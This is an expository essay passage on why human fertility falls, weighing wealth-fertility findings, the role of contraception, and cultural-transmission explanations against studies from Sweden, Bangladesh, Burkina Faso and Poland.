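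Stulp and colleagues also looked at net worth, what people own minus what they owe, which can matter more than income when a family goes without pay for a while. White women with a higher net worth were more likely to have a first and a second child. But in almost every group of men and women, people with a higher net worth were less likely to have a third. So wealth seems to help Americans have two children, but not more. The patterns also differed between ethnic groups. Among black men, for example, higher lifetime income was associated with slightly fewer children, while higher net worth was associated with more.

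In Sweden, women with higher incomes used to have fewer children, but this pattern has reversed. Kolk reports that among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income, who were mostly homemakers, had the most children. In later cohorts, women with little or no income had the fewest, and above a certain income all women had similar numbers. These income figures include parental leave pay and child allowances, which mothers receive because they have children. When only income from work is counted, the older pattern lasted longer and reversed only among the youngest women he studied.

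The link between education and number of children has changed in a similar way. Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues compared people born from 1940 onwards in four Nordic countries. More educated women used to have fewer children than less educated women, but this difference has disappeared in all of the countries except Finland. More educated men still have more children than less educated men. Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues (2025) find in *Growing divergences* that first births have recently fallen rapidly across the Nordic countries, and have fallen most among people with less education.

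The Nordic countries have unusually generous childcare and parental leave, so the same might not be true elsewhere. Italy is a harder test, because it gives families less support and fewer women have jobs. Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues (2026), in *Positive effects of his and her income on first births*, used tax records to follow people in Tuscany from 2003 to 2022. Higher earlier income made a first birth more likely for both women and men. Among 161,948 married couples, those with two high earners were the most likely to become parents and those with two low earners the least. If a woman's high wage mainly discouraged births because she would lose more income by spending time on children, couples in which only the man earned a lot should have been the most likely to become parents.

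These results concern first births, and couples who start earlier do not necessarily end up with larger families. But the results are consistent with other research. Van Wijk and Billari (2024), in *Fertility postponement, economic uncertainty, and the increasing income prerequisites of parenthood*, followed people in seven countries and found that income had become a stronger predictor of a first birth over the past two decades, especially for women. Stulp and Barrett (2015), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, reviewed studies that followed people over time, most of which found that wealth raised fertility. They add that fertility still seems to be below the level that would maximise fitness.

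### More children within each group, fewer across groups

A richer population can have fewer births than a poorer one even when richer people have more children than their neighbours. Mongolia is an example. Alvergne and Lummaa (2014), in *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia*, studied the country after its recent change from socialism to mass privatisation. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals 'women are driven by status and wealth'*, they used a 2003 national survey of 8,399 households and about 9,000 women. Among women who had finished having children, reproductive success was lowest in the cities, but in every region, including the cities, it was higher for wealthier women than for poorer ones.

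The earlier model can produce the same pattern. In the invented figures below, the amount a child seems to need, c, is 1 in the village, 2.5 in the town and 6 in the city, and each couple has E/(2c) children.

| Place | Poorer couple | Richer couple | Average resources | Average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village (c = 1) | 8 to spend, 4 children | 10 to spend, 5 children | 9 | 4.5 |
| Town (c = 2.5) | 15 to spend, 3 children | 20 to spend, 4 children | 17.5 | 3.5 |
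| City (c = 6) | 24 to spend, 2 children | 36 to spend, 3 children | 30 | 2.5 |

In each place the richer couple have one more child than the poorer couple. But on average the city couples have more than three times the resources of the village couples and two fewer children. A researcher who pooled all six couples and ignored where they lived would find a correlation of about −0.6 between wealth and number of children, and might conclude that wealth made people have fewer children. Alvergne and Lummaa think that studies of modern countries have often made this mistake.

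How researchers measure wealth can create the same confusion. In poor countries, surveys often count possessions such as televisions, which a family is more likely to own if it lives near shops, electricity and paid jobs. In *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, Hackman and Hruschka (2020) therefore distinguish what a household can afford, which they expect to raise fertility, from nearby market opportunities, which may lower fertility. They used data on 562,324 women and counted farm wealth as well as goods bought in the market. A family with a large herd and no television may be able to afford a lot but have almost none of the opportunities that make people put off having children.

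In Mongolia, women's fertility seems to have depended partly on the opportunities education gave them. Women with more education had fewer children in every region, but education made them richer only in the cities. As markets developed there, women who postponed having children to study became wealthier, so wealth became associated with lower fertility. The Royal Society's *Study investigates how Mongolian fertility is linked to wealth* reports that education delayed childbearing three times as strongly in cities as in remote rural areas, where it created fewer opportunities. Alvergne and Lummaa conclude that selection gave people a psychology that responds to chances to raise their status, rather than one that maximises fertility.

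Their data fit this conclusion but do not establish it. Becker's theory also predicts that women will stay at school longer where schooling pays more, and it includes no claim about what people evolved to want. Many of the women were still young enough in 2003 to have more children, so some who had postponed having them may have caught up later.

### What becomes of Vining's problem and Kaplan's theory

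For men, the Swedish registers contradict Vining's claim that success went with more children only between 1935 and 1960. Men born between 1940 and 1970 had most of their children after 1960, and richer men had more children in every cohort. Vining's claim held up better for women in Britain and the United States, though probably in part because having children reduced their earnings. In the Nordic countries, the claim has mostly stopped being true for women too.

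So the inverse relationship that he called the central problem of sociobiology depends on sex, country, date and the measure of success. But the newer findings do not restore the postulate he attacked, that people use favourable circumstances to leave more descendants, because they show only that richer people have somewhat more children than their neighbours, not that they have as many as they could. A well-paid Swede with three children has reproduced more than a poor man with none, but the Uppsala results suggest that he would have left more descendants with five.

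Kaplan's theory also needs some revision. He and Lancaster expected the rich and the poor to have families of the same size, because rich parents would raise their spending on each child in step with their income. In Sweden and Tuscany, rich parents apparently raise it by slightly less than that. One possible reason in Sweden is that the state pays for most schooling and childcare, so a rich family can give a third child a good education without paying for all of it. Public support is weaker in Italy and can't explain the result there, but high earners can pay other people to look after their children.

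This is compatible with the theory's main claim, because c can rise over time for everyone even if it differs little between rich and poor neighbours. Births would then fall as the country grew richer, even though richer couples had larger families at any given time. But Lam's objection applies here too, because researchers who choose c after seeing the birth rates can fit almost any pattern. To test the theory properly, they would have to measure what couples, before they have children, think a child needs, and see whether those with higher standards go on to have fewer children than equally rich couples with lower ones. They would also have to show that parents greatly overestimate what children need to have families of their own, which the Uppsala results suggest is true.

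If Kaplan is right, seeking wealth can still lead to more children, because couples who earn more than their neighbours can afford more children by local standards. Their families are small because those standards are so high. The richer city couple in the table have three children on resources of 36, but if they thought a child needed only as much as the village couples do, the same formula would give them 18.

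## Did contraception break the link between sex and children?

In Kaplan's theory, people have small families because they think each child needs so much. A better-known explanation, which assumes much less about parents, is that natural selection gave people a strong desire for sex and a tendency to love babies once they arrived. For most of history this was enough to keep people reproducing, because sex usually led to children whether or not people wanted a large family. On this account, births fell when contraception let people have sex without conceiving.

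This may explain why people have so little desire for large families. It explains much less well why births began to fall, and in its simplest form it can't explain why couples who use contraception still have children.

### The account in its best form

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) agreed with evolutionary psychologists that people have no general mechanism for maximising fitness, so he saw no reason to expect every evolved desire to promote reproduction in new conditions. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, all for enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, even though wealthier Efe men were more likely to find wives. Symons didn't look for a hidden benefit in smoking, because the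 drugs were new to the Efe and acted on brains that evolved without them.

He took the same view of low fertility. Most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more, he wrote, because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Against Nature*, adds that when children were hard to postpone, people who enjoyed sex, health, friends and children tended to leave more descendants, whether or not they wanted descendants for their own sake. Quillette's *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (2025), a tribute to Symons, points out that contraception doesn't put people off sex, and that sperm banks don't have to stop men from secretly making extra donations. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would want to donate as often as he could.

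The journalist Robert Wright gave a simpler version in *The Moral Animal*, which Econlib (2010) quotes. He wrote that people evolved to love sex and then to love the baby, but "not necessarily to anticipate loving the consequences". Pinker lists children among the things people enjoy, so his version allows for couples who plan to have them. In Wright's version, couples with reliable contraception might never learn that they would have loved a baby.

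### Births fell before the pill

French couples had no modern contraceptives when their fertility began to fall before 1789, so they must have relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. British fertility was below replacement by the 1930s, and American fertility had fallen to 2.12 births per woman by 1935, about 25 years before the pill went on sale. Condoms and diaphragms were available by then, so Britain and the United States are weaker evidence than France that fertility can fall without modern contraceptives.

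Some later declines also happened with little use of modern contraception. Aitken (2024), in *What is driving the global decline of human fertility*, notes that Japanese fertility fell decades before the pill became legal there in 1999, though couples could use condoms and abortion. Albania is a better example because its fertility fell dramatically between 1960 and 1990, while contraception was illegal. Across countries, fertility is lower where more people use contraception (R² = 0.775). But people who want small families have more reason to use it, so this correlation would appear even if contraception only helped them carry out a decision they had already made. Aitken concludes that contraception enables the fall in births but does not drive it.

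Withdrawal can make families much smaller even though it often fails. Suppose a couple have a 20 per cent chance of conceiving each month, and that after each conception the woman can't conceive again for 21 months because of pregnancy and breastfeeding. They take five months on average to conceive, so births come about 26 months apart and they have about nine children in 20 years. If withdrawal prevents nine out of ten conceptions, the average wait rises to 50 months and they have three or four. Couples who wanted only one or two therefore had to combine old methods or be lucky. A method that prevents 99 out of 100 conceptions would leave about six in ten couples with no births over the same 20 years.

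Late marriage also kept births down. *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett 1994) compares six European countries around 1800 with developing countries in 1990. The European countries had about 31 births a year per 1,000 people, roughly the same as lower-middle-income countries in 1990 and fewer than the poorest countries, which had 38. Norway had 27, compared with 33 in France, although French couples were the ones who had begun to limit their families. Norwegians had fewer births largely because they married late. The comparison is rough because these rates also depend on the share of people who are of childbearing age.

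Couples who marry late or abstain have fewer children by having less sex. This is a problem for the popular account that contraception broke the link between sex and children, because it means people could restrain their desire for sex, either to have a smaller family or because custom required them to wait. Withdrawal, which does separate sex from conception, is very old. Econlib argues that people could have sex without reproducing as soon as they worked out where babies came from.

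### Do women have as many children as they want?

Pritchett found that women in poor countries had only slightly more children than they wanted. They would have had many more than they wanted if births there were mostly an unintended result of sex. In Cameroon in 1978, women had 6.4 children and wanted 6.1, while in Sri Lanka in 1987 they had 2.6 and wanted 2.2. Across developing countries, differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility.

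Pritchett's measure of desired fertility is likely to fit actual fertility closely because it starts from women's actual births and leaves out only those beyond the number each woman said she wanted. Suppose women in one country marry at 16 and so have more births than women in another, who marry at 24. If none of the women describe any of these births as unwanted, the whole difference counts as a difference in desire. Pritchett also used the number of children that women called ideal, which is not calculated from births. It accounted for only 65 per cent of the differences in fertility, and he attributes this lower figure to measurement error.

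Mothers may also be reluctant to say they didn't want a child they already have. Pritchett dealt with this by using a question about whether women with two, four or six children wanted another, and his results hardly changed.

Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994) immediately disputed his conclusion that family planning programmes have little effect, though they agreed in *The Impact of Population Policies* that social and economic conditions were very important. The advocacy group C-Fam reports in *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack* that Günther and Harttgen later repeated the analysis and mostly confirmed it, but found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than women elsewhere to have the number of children they wanted.

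The demographer John Bongaarts (2024), in *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, objects that Pritchett drew conclusions about change over time from a comparison of countries at a single point in time. Studies that followed countries over time attribute between 53 and 74 per cent of the fall in fertility to women wanting fewer children. If fertility fell from six births per woman to three, women would have, on average, 1.6 to 2.2 fewer wanted births and 0.8 to 1.4 fewer unwanted ones. Bongaarts thinks these studies may slightly overstate this effect.

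Ibitoye, Casterline and Zhang reached almost the opposite conclusion from Pritchett. They attributed less than 10 per cent of the rise in modern contraceptive use to changes in what women wanted, and most of the rest to women acting on wishes they already had. Bongaarts objects that they judged what women wanted by whether they wanted any more children, which depends on when women start their families as well as on how many children they want. Suppose women wanted five children and had them all by 30, while their daughters want three but have only one by 30 because they start later. At 30, the daughters are more likely than their mothers were to say they want another child, even though they want smaller families.

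Bongaarts also argues that people try harder to prevent births when they want fewer children. A woman who has all the children she wants by 25 could have another six before menopause, so she has a strong reason to use contraception carefully. Some of the improvement in birth control therefore results from wanting fewer children.

Better control over births seems to have mattered more than Pritchett thought, but in most estimates it accounts for less than half of the fall in fertility. The rest came from people wanting smaller families, which contraception does not explain.

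### What happens when contraception becomes free

Pritchett compares contraception to motor oil, which is such a small part of the cost of a car that making it free would lead few people to buy another car. One estimate he cites implies that making the pill free, when it cost an average of $38 a year, would reduce fertility by about 0.26 births per woman. In Indonesia, researchers estimated that doubling the price of every method would reduce the share of couples using contraception only from 43 to 40 per cent.

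Experiments give better evidence, because researchers decide who gets the contraceptives. In 1975, a project in the Matlab region of Bangladesh delivered free pills and condoms to homes in randomly chosen villages. In the second year, fertility in those villages was 1.8 per cent higher than in the comparison villages. A more extensive programme began in Matlab in 1977, and Pritchett accepts that it had a measurable effect on births.

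In rural Burkina Faso, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues randomised access to free modern contraception among 14,545 households (*The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, 2025). Women who had free access for three years did not have fewer births, and the researchers could rule out even a modest effect. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes additions to the trial that addressed mistaken beliefs about child mortality, limited exposure to other views on family size, and social pressure. Free contraception made no difference to births even when combined with these.

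The trial is strong evidence against Wright's version, at least for these women. Free contraception let them have sex without conceiving, yet they had as many babies as other women. But three years is a short time to change family size, and rural parents may want children for their labour or for support in old age. The trial suggests that the women wanted children, but it doesn't show whether they wanted them for their own sake.

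Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, concludes that access to modern contraception did not by itself reduce the fertility of whole populations, though programmes may have done more when they also persuaded people to use it. A trial in Burkina Faso suggests that what people hear on the radio affects whether they use contraception. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2021), in *The Media or the Message*, gave radios to 1,500 women and arranged for eight of 16 local stations to run a family planning campaign for two and a half years. In areas without the campaign, women who received a radio used less contraception than women who did not.

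### Do people want children for their own sake?

Symons described new environments as natural experiments that can reveal how evolved desires work. Contraception, for example, removes births that people would have had only because they wanted sex, so the remaining births show what else they want. On Wright's account, couples with reliable contraception should have children only by accident or for some outside reason, such as family pressure. But Stulp and colleagues found that far fewer Americans had no children, or only one, than would be expected by chance.

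Choices about sperm donation, fertility treatment and adoption help to show whether people want sex, genetic descendants or children to raise. Men could have many genetic children by donating sperm, but few are eager to. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation put up with injections, a surgical procedure and often large bills to have a baby without sex. Adoptive parents go to great trouble to raise a child who inherited none of their genes. A desire to raise children explains all three better than a desire for sex or for descendants. But people who adopt or seek treatment probably want children more than most, so their behaviour doesn't show how widespread the desire is.

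The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the desire for children is very widespread. He writes on Econlib that the vast majority of women, and even a majority of men, admit to some degree of "baby fever", although he gives no data. He also quotes biblical promises of descendants as numerous as the stars, which would have had little appeal to people who didn't want children. One of his readers asked why so many people use contraception if they have a grand desire for hordes of children. Caplan and his reader could both be right if most people want some children but few want many.

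Surveys of ideal family size offer some evidence that something other than contraception, such as money, age or the lack of a partner, keeps people from having as many children as they want. In Pritchett's data, women in Sri Lanka considered 3.1 children ideal when fertility was 2.6 births per woman, and women in Cameroon considered eight ideal when it was 6.4. Kaplan and Lancaster noted that some women in the United States who waited to have children had fewer than they wanted. However, an ideal may describe what people would want in better circumstances, and the Sri Lankan average may include older women who grew up expecting larger families.

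People also seem to distinguish between wanting a child and needing one. Wang and Feng (2026), in *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults*, analysed survey answers from 10,671 married or cohabiting people aged 22 to 49. They found that emotional fulfilment was a separate motive from family responsibility and from the traditional usefulness of children. This doesn't show that the desire for a child evolved, because people could learn from others to expect emotional fulfilment from having one.

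Twin studies would not settle whether selection favoured wanting children. If identical twins agreed more closely than fraternal twins about how many children they wanted, genes would probably explain some of the differences between people, but this would not show that selection favoured the desire. Finding no genetic influence would not rule out selection either, because, as Symons points out, consistent selection tends to use up genetic variation. If selection had given everyone the same desire for children, the remaining differences could all come from people's circumstances.

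McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016), in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, reviewed research on what motivates people to have children and found that the psychology behind these decisions was poorly understood. Much of the work only measured correlations, and the experiments included few people outside rich Western countries. McAllister and colleagues recommended more experiments, for example to test whether spending time with babies makes people want one.

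*Explaining below replacement fertility and increasing childlessness* proposes that people also evolved a "legacy drive", a wish to leave something of themselves behind. Children used to be the main way to satisfy it, but people can now do so through their work or ideas. This could explain why some people put a career before children, but the idea is hard to test because almost any achievement could count as a legacy.

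### Why people might want only a few children

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* notes that many evolutionary psychologists accept the contraception account but have produced almost no theoretical work on the fall in fertility. Some of the necessary theory exists elsewhere. Samuelson and Swinkels's model explains why selection would make people want sex even if they also wanted descendants. Economists have built growth models in which husbands and wives want different amounts of sex and bargain over contraception, but the models don't explain how selection produced those desires. A full theory would have to predict how strongly people would want a second or a fifth child.

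A simple example shows how a direct desire for children would work alongside a desire for sex. Suppose a couple value their first child at 12, their second at 6, their third at 4, and in general their *k*th child at 12/*k*. Each child costs 5 to raise. Avoiding a birth also has a cost, *a*, because the couple must give up sex or enjoy it less. They have another child if

12/*k* + *a* > 5.

If they can avoid births only by abstaining, and *a* is 2.5, they have four children. With withdrawal, *a* might be 1.5, and they have three. With free and reliable contraception, *a* is zero and they have two. Contraception has prevented the births they would have accepted for the sake of sex, and they still have the two children they wanted.

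The couple could also go from three children to two without any new method of contraception. If the cost of raising a child rises from 5 to 7, withdrawal is enough. Something like this could have happened in France, though French couples may instead have come to value children less. Making contraception free can also have no effect. If a child costs only 2.2 to raise, the couple have five children whether contraception costs 0.1 or nothing. This may be what happened in Burkina Faso.

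The example also suggests why selection might not have made people want many children. Suppose a second couple value each child twice as much as the first couple do, and a third couple want no children. When avoiding a birth costs more than 5, all three couples have as many children as they can, so selection doesn't favour the second couple. When contraception is free, the first couple have two children, the second have four and the third have none.

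But this works only if birth control was rare or very costly for most of human evolution. If couples could avoid a birth at a cost of 2.5, the first couple would have four children and the second would have nine. If the extra children survived, selection would then have strongly favoured wanting more children. So if withdrawal is as old as Econlib suggests, either people seldom used it to limit their families or the births it prevented would have added few surviving children.

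## Did small families spread because people copied one another?

French couples had to want fewer children before they would use withdrawal to limit their families. They may have learned that preference from other people. Researchers in cultural evolution study how beliefs and practices become more or less common as people learn them from one another, and since the 1980s they have used the fall in births as a standard example. They argue that learning from others evolved because it usually helped people survive and raise children, but that it can spread a practice that leaves people with fewer descendants.

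On the cultural account, couples may have fewer children because their neighbours have, which could explain why births sometimes fall among couples whose own circumstances have hardly changed. Becker's theory attributes the fall to changes in couples' income, wages or costs.

### Why people copy

Learning from others is often easier than working things out alone. Sear (2015), in *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility*, gives the example of a chimpanzee that learns to fish for termites by watching another use a stick. Copying is especially useful for decisions about family size, because people have too few children to learn much from their own experience. A woman who knows 20 other families can see how far apart births were in the ones where the mother stayed healthy and the children survived.

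The anthropologist Heidi Colleran explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that people can judge a practice by its results, by the standing of those who follow it, or by how many people follow it. Standing and popularity are easier to observe than results, but they can mislead. A boy who copies everything a great hunter does will learn to make good arrows, but may also pick up habits that have nothing to do with hunting.

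Whether a preference for small families spreads also depends on whom people learn from. If daughters learned only from their mothers, the preference would soon become rare, because the women who held it would have fewer daughters to teach. But people can also learn it from teachers, employers and friends, so it can spread even though those who hold it have few children.

Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, suggest that selection left people so open to influence over childbearing, despite its importance to fitness, because human mothers often have several dependent children at once and can't raise them without help. A woman who took more than her share of the group's help could lose it, so it was safer to follow the group's view of when to have children. That view probably served her fitness fairly well while many members of the group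 were her relatives. This explains why people follow local norms about births, but not why those norms came to favour two children.

### Giving up children for position

Colleran separates the origin of low fertility from its spread and its persistence, because each may have a different cause. People can copy small families only once somebody has one. Low fertility's persistence depends partly on whether people keep learning from others rather than from their parents.

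Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, proposed that small families began to spread through people in influential positions. Most people can become parents, but these positions are scarce, since a company has only one chief executive. People who put off having children to study or work are more likely to get them, and become more visible when they do. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils without ever mentioning family size, because they can see how she lives.

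Suppose 10 of 100 women prefer small families and have one daughter each, while the other 90 have two each. If daughters copy their mothers, only 10 of the 190 women in the next generation, or 5 per cent, will prefer small families. Now suppose the women with small families hold half of the prestigious positions, and a quarter of daughters copy a woman in such a position instead of their mother. The share who prefer small families then rises from 10 to 16 per cent, even though women with that preference have half as many daughters as the others.

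The example works only because women with prestige have smaller families than other women. Colleran points out that cultural models typically assume this without explaining it. The assumption fits the start of the historical declines, which she says began among wealthier people. It fits present-day Sweden badly, because a Swede who copied the family sizes of the rich would not have an unusually small family. But prestige is different from income, and an actor or a teacher may have more influence than a wealthy landlord.

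It is also hard to tell whether people copy the successful blindly or reason from their example, because birth records would look the same either way. A couple may notice that the most prosperous family in the village has two children and conclude that having two made the family prosperous. They would then be weighing costs and benefits much as Becker assumed, using their neighbours as evidence.

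### Conformity and schooling

People who copy the majority will at first resist any new practice. Suppose each woman looks at three acquaintances and does what most of them do. If 20 per cent of women limit their families, only about 10 per cent of the next generation will, but if 60 per cent do, about 65 per cent of the next generation will. The practice dies out if it starts below half and takes over if it starts above half.

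Conformity could therefore explain why births fall quickly once a decline is well under way. It could also explain why Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, still have large families. But it can't explain how a community gets past the halfway point.

Schooling may help small families spread through a community. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, which Colleran describes, parents pass on a taste for education to their children. As average education rises, young people learn more from teachers and other adults and less from their parents. Even if parents have only a slight tendency to pass on this taste, a preference for small families can spread along with it, faster than it could through parents alone.

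Jeremy Kendal, Ihara and Feldman built a similar model with two added obstacles. People tend to conform to a norm of large families, and natural selection works against small ones. Small families can still spread if people learn enough from their peers and do not conform too strongly. The more education people have, the less they need to learn from peers for this to happen.

In a further model that links several communities, people in a village with little schooling can pick up the preference for small families from better-educated neighbours. Births there fall at a lower level of education than they would if the village were isolated. This fits Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's finding that fertility declines increasingly began at very different income levels.

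All these models show that small families could spread in this way even while selection favours large ones, but they don't show that it happened. Colleran notes that they usually leave out differences in people's resources. Everyone in them can have the family size they prefer, whereas a real couple may want four children and be able to afford only two.

### Less advice from relatives

Newson and colleagues think the important change was that people began talking more with non-relatives as they moved away for education and work. A woman's children add to her mother's inclusive fitness but not to her colleagues'. If relatives encourage births slightly more than other people do, norms should gradually come to favour smaller families as contact with relatives declines.

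To test whether relatives do this, Newson and colleagues recruited 379 women, most of them British. Each read one of 16 versions of a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in half the versions and her friend in the others. Participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

Playing Nicola's mother rather than a friend made no clear difference to the women's replies, but it did affect their own opinions. When Nicola was happily married, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about twice as high among women who had played her mother as among those who had played a friend. When her husband was dying of a brain tumour, they were only about a quarter as high.

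Newson and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to whether a choice will lead to reproductive success when the person choosing is a relative. This is weak support for their explanation of the fall in births, because the hypothesis is about what people tell one another and the women's replies did not differ clearly. The greater encouragement in the happy marriage was not statistically significant on its own. When the husband was dying, playing the mother made women less favourable to a birth, whereas the explanation needs relatives to encourage births overall.

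Their mathematical model shows what a bias of this kind could do. Suppose a person learns either a large-family norm or a small-family norm, and that parents have a weight of *A* in what she learns while non-relatives have a weight of 1 − *A*. Parents who hold the small-family norm still teach the large-family one with probability *b*. Non-relatives who hold the large-family norm teach the small-family one with probability *d*. Leaving natural selection aside, the share of people with the large-family norm eventually settles at

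*Ab* / [*Ab* + (1 − *A*)*d*].

If the two biases are equally strong, the share of people with the large-family norm eventually equals *A*, the weight of parents. So if *A* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the share will eventually fall from 90 to 30 per cent, even if both biases are very weak.

But weak biases have this effect slowly. If *b* and *d* are both 0.05, the share moves only 5 per cent of the remaining distance in each generation, so half of the change takes about 14 generations, or more than three centuries. South Korea's fall in births took less than one generation. Copying could match that speed only if the biases were far stronger or people revised their views many times during their lives as they talked to others.

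Relatives could also affect family size through the practical help they give. Newson and colleagues discuss Paul Turke's earlier proposal that people judge how many children they can raise partly by how much help they expect from relatives. A couple who move to a city lose the grandmother's childcare as well as her advice, so if they then have fewer children, the move alone does not show which loss mattered. Colleran adds that relatives' effects on fertility vary greatly, so we should not assume that they always encourage births.

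### Did births fall along lines of language?

If people learn family size from one another, births should fall at similar times among people who talk to one another, even if their incomes differ. The Princeton European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale began in the 1960s, dated the fall in births within marriage across hundreds of European provinces. It found that provinces had very different levels of industry, schooling and child mortality when their births began to fall.

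*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) cites the project's main volume for two patterns that fit the idea that people copied one another. Fertility often declined differently in neighbouring populations at similar levels of development, especially where language, religion or ethnicity divided them. Declines could also spread between regions at different levels of development if they shared a language or religion.

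These patterns suggest copying, but people who share a language often also share laws, inheritance customs and trade. A province can also contain factory towns and remote farms, so its average may not reflect the economic changes that affected particular couples.

*Fertility and Modernity*, by the economists Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg, measures cultural closeness more precisely, by how far the languages of European regions were from French. Between 1830 and 1970, births fell earlier in regions whose languages were closer to French. Regions with more schooling and fewer infant deaths also had lower fertility, so copying was not the only influence. But France was poorer and less industrial than England, so it is hard to see why closeness to French would matter if industry alone drove the decline.

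Copying from France can't explain why births fell in France itself. Blanc attributes the early French decline mainly to the weakening influence of the Catholic Church. If he is right, the main cause there was also cultural, but it was a loss of religious authority rather than imitation of people who already had small families.

A trial in 1877 gives a sharper test because it changed what people heard about birth control without changing wages or schools. British authorities prosecuted Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for republishing a pamphlet on contraception, and the case drew enormous publicity. In *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon find that births fell soon afterwards in Britain, and that they also fell among people of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa, relative to their neighbours of other origins.

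British Canadians lived in much the same economy as other Canadians, so an economic change in Britain is unlikely to explain why their births fell too. But the trial could have lowered births in several ways. Couples learned from it about contraceptive methods and saw that respectable people were willing to defend them in public. They may already have wanted fewer children and only felt able to limit births after the trial.

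Television in Brazil provides similar evidence from the twentieth century. The Globo network reached different parts of the country at different times, and most of the leading women in its soap operas had no children or only one. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea find that women had fewer births in areas that received Globo. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Viewers also seem to have named children after characters, which suggests that they took cues from the programmes. Television could also have reduced births in other ways, for example by advertising consumer goods.

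The Burkina Faso trial did not reduce births, even where it addressed social pressure. New ideas about family size therefore do not necessarily spread just because people hear them.

Economic change leaves much of the more recent decline in fertility unexplained. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) finds that countries with more education, higher incomes and lower mortality tend to have lower fertility. But over the past 60 years, fertility fell only slightly more in the countries that improved most on these measures. The paper argues that marriage and inheritance customs, together with the spread of norms, help to explain the difference. The weak link between these improvements and falling fertility is consistent with copying, but is not direct evidence of it.

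### A contest in Bangladesh

Most studies look for evidence of one explanation at a time, but the anthropologist Mary Shenk and her colleagues compared three in Matlab, the rural district of Bangladesh where researchers had earlier tested home delivery of contraceptives. Births per woman there fell from 6.7 in 1966 to 2.6 in 2010, according to Naimul Haq's report for the news site SciDev.Net.

In *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline*, Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013) used records that began in 1966 and covered more than 200,000 people. They also interviewed 799 women in 2010. The women were aged 20 to 64 and had been married for at least five years, according to Phys.org's *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013).

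Medical News Today describes how the researchers sorted 64 variables into three groups. They used variables about risk and mortality to test whether parents have fewer children when more of their children are likely to survive. They used economic variables to test whether parents respond to the rising cost of children and the growing reward for investing in themselves and their children. They used cultural variables to test the influence of other people's views on the value of children, the ideal family size and contraception.

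Shenk and colleagues then compared how well models built from these groups predicted family size. A model with more variables can nearly always fit the data better, so comparisons of this kind penalise complexity. One common score is

2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and *L* is the probability it gives to the data. Lower scores are better. Suppose an economic model estimates 12 quantities and has a ln *L* of −1,480, while a cultural model estimates 6 and has a ln *L* of −1,500. The economic model scores 2,984 and the cultural one 3,012, so the economic model wins despite its larger penalty.

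In Matlab, the economic models best predicted family size, whether the researchers counted all births or only surviving children. But Shenk and colleagues also found some support for the other two explanations, and found that all three worked together. The study is valuable because it tested all three on the same families. In many earlier studies, researchers could show only that their preferred explanation did better than none.

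The result is less decisive about what caused the fall over time. Suppose every woman in a district once had six children. A new norm then lowers that number by three for every woman, and schooling lowers it by one more for the half who went to school. Average births fall from 6 to 2.5, and the norm accounts for 3 of the 3.5 births. But researchers who compare women after the change would find that those with schooling have two children and those without have three. Schooling explains all of that difference, and the norm explains none because everyone shares it.

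The interviews in Matlab included women of different generations, so they could capture some of the change over time. But schooling and small-family norms probably spread together, so some of the norms' effect could appear in a model as an effect of schooling. Researchers can also record a woman's years at school more accurately than the views of everyone who influenced her, which favors economic variables in any comparison with social ones.

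Matlab was also unusual. Van Ginneken and Razzaque (2003), in *Supply and demand factors in the fertility decline in Matlab, Bangladesh*, found that the family planning programme contributed substantially to the fertility decline in the area that received it. Shenk told Medical News Today that face-to-face programmes offering health services or contraception worked better than advertising. A visiting health worker's success would fit all three explanations, because she may save children's lives, make contraception easier to get, and show that a respected woman approves of small families.

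### Educated neighbours in Poland

Colleran and colleagues looked more directly for the influence of other people. In 2009 and 2010 they interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in a farming area of southern Poland. The communities were close together, had similar economies, and shared a religion and ethnicity. Yet women aged 45 and over averaged 3.0 children in one community and 4.8 in another.

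Women had fewer children when they or their neighbours had more schooling. An increase of one standard deviation in a woman's education was associated with 13 per cent fewer children. The same increase in her community's average education was associated with 18 per cent fewer, after the researchers adjusted for wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the market economy. Their model predicted 1.6 children for women in the most educated community and 3.3 for those in the least educated, independent of the women's own characteristics.

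Colleran and colleagues expected that if competition over children's prospects caused this pattern, highly educated women would reduce their family size most when they lived among other educated women. They found no sign of this. The differences between communities came from less educated women, who had fewer children where more of their neighbours had been to university.

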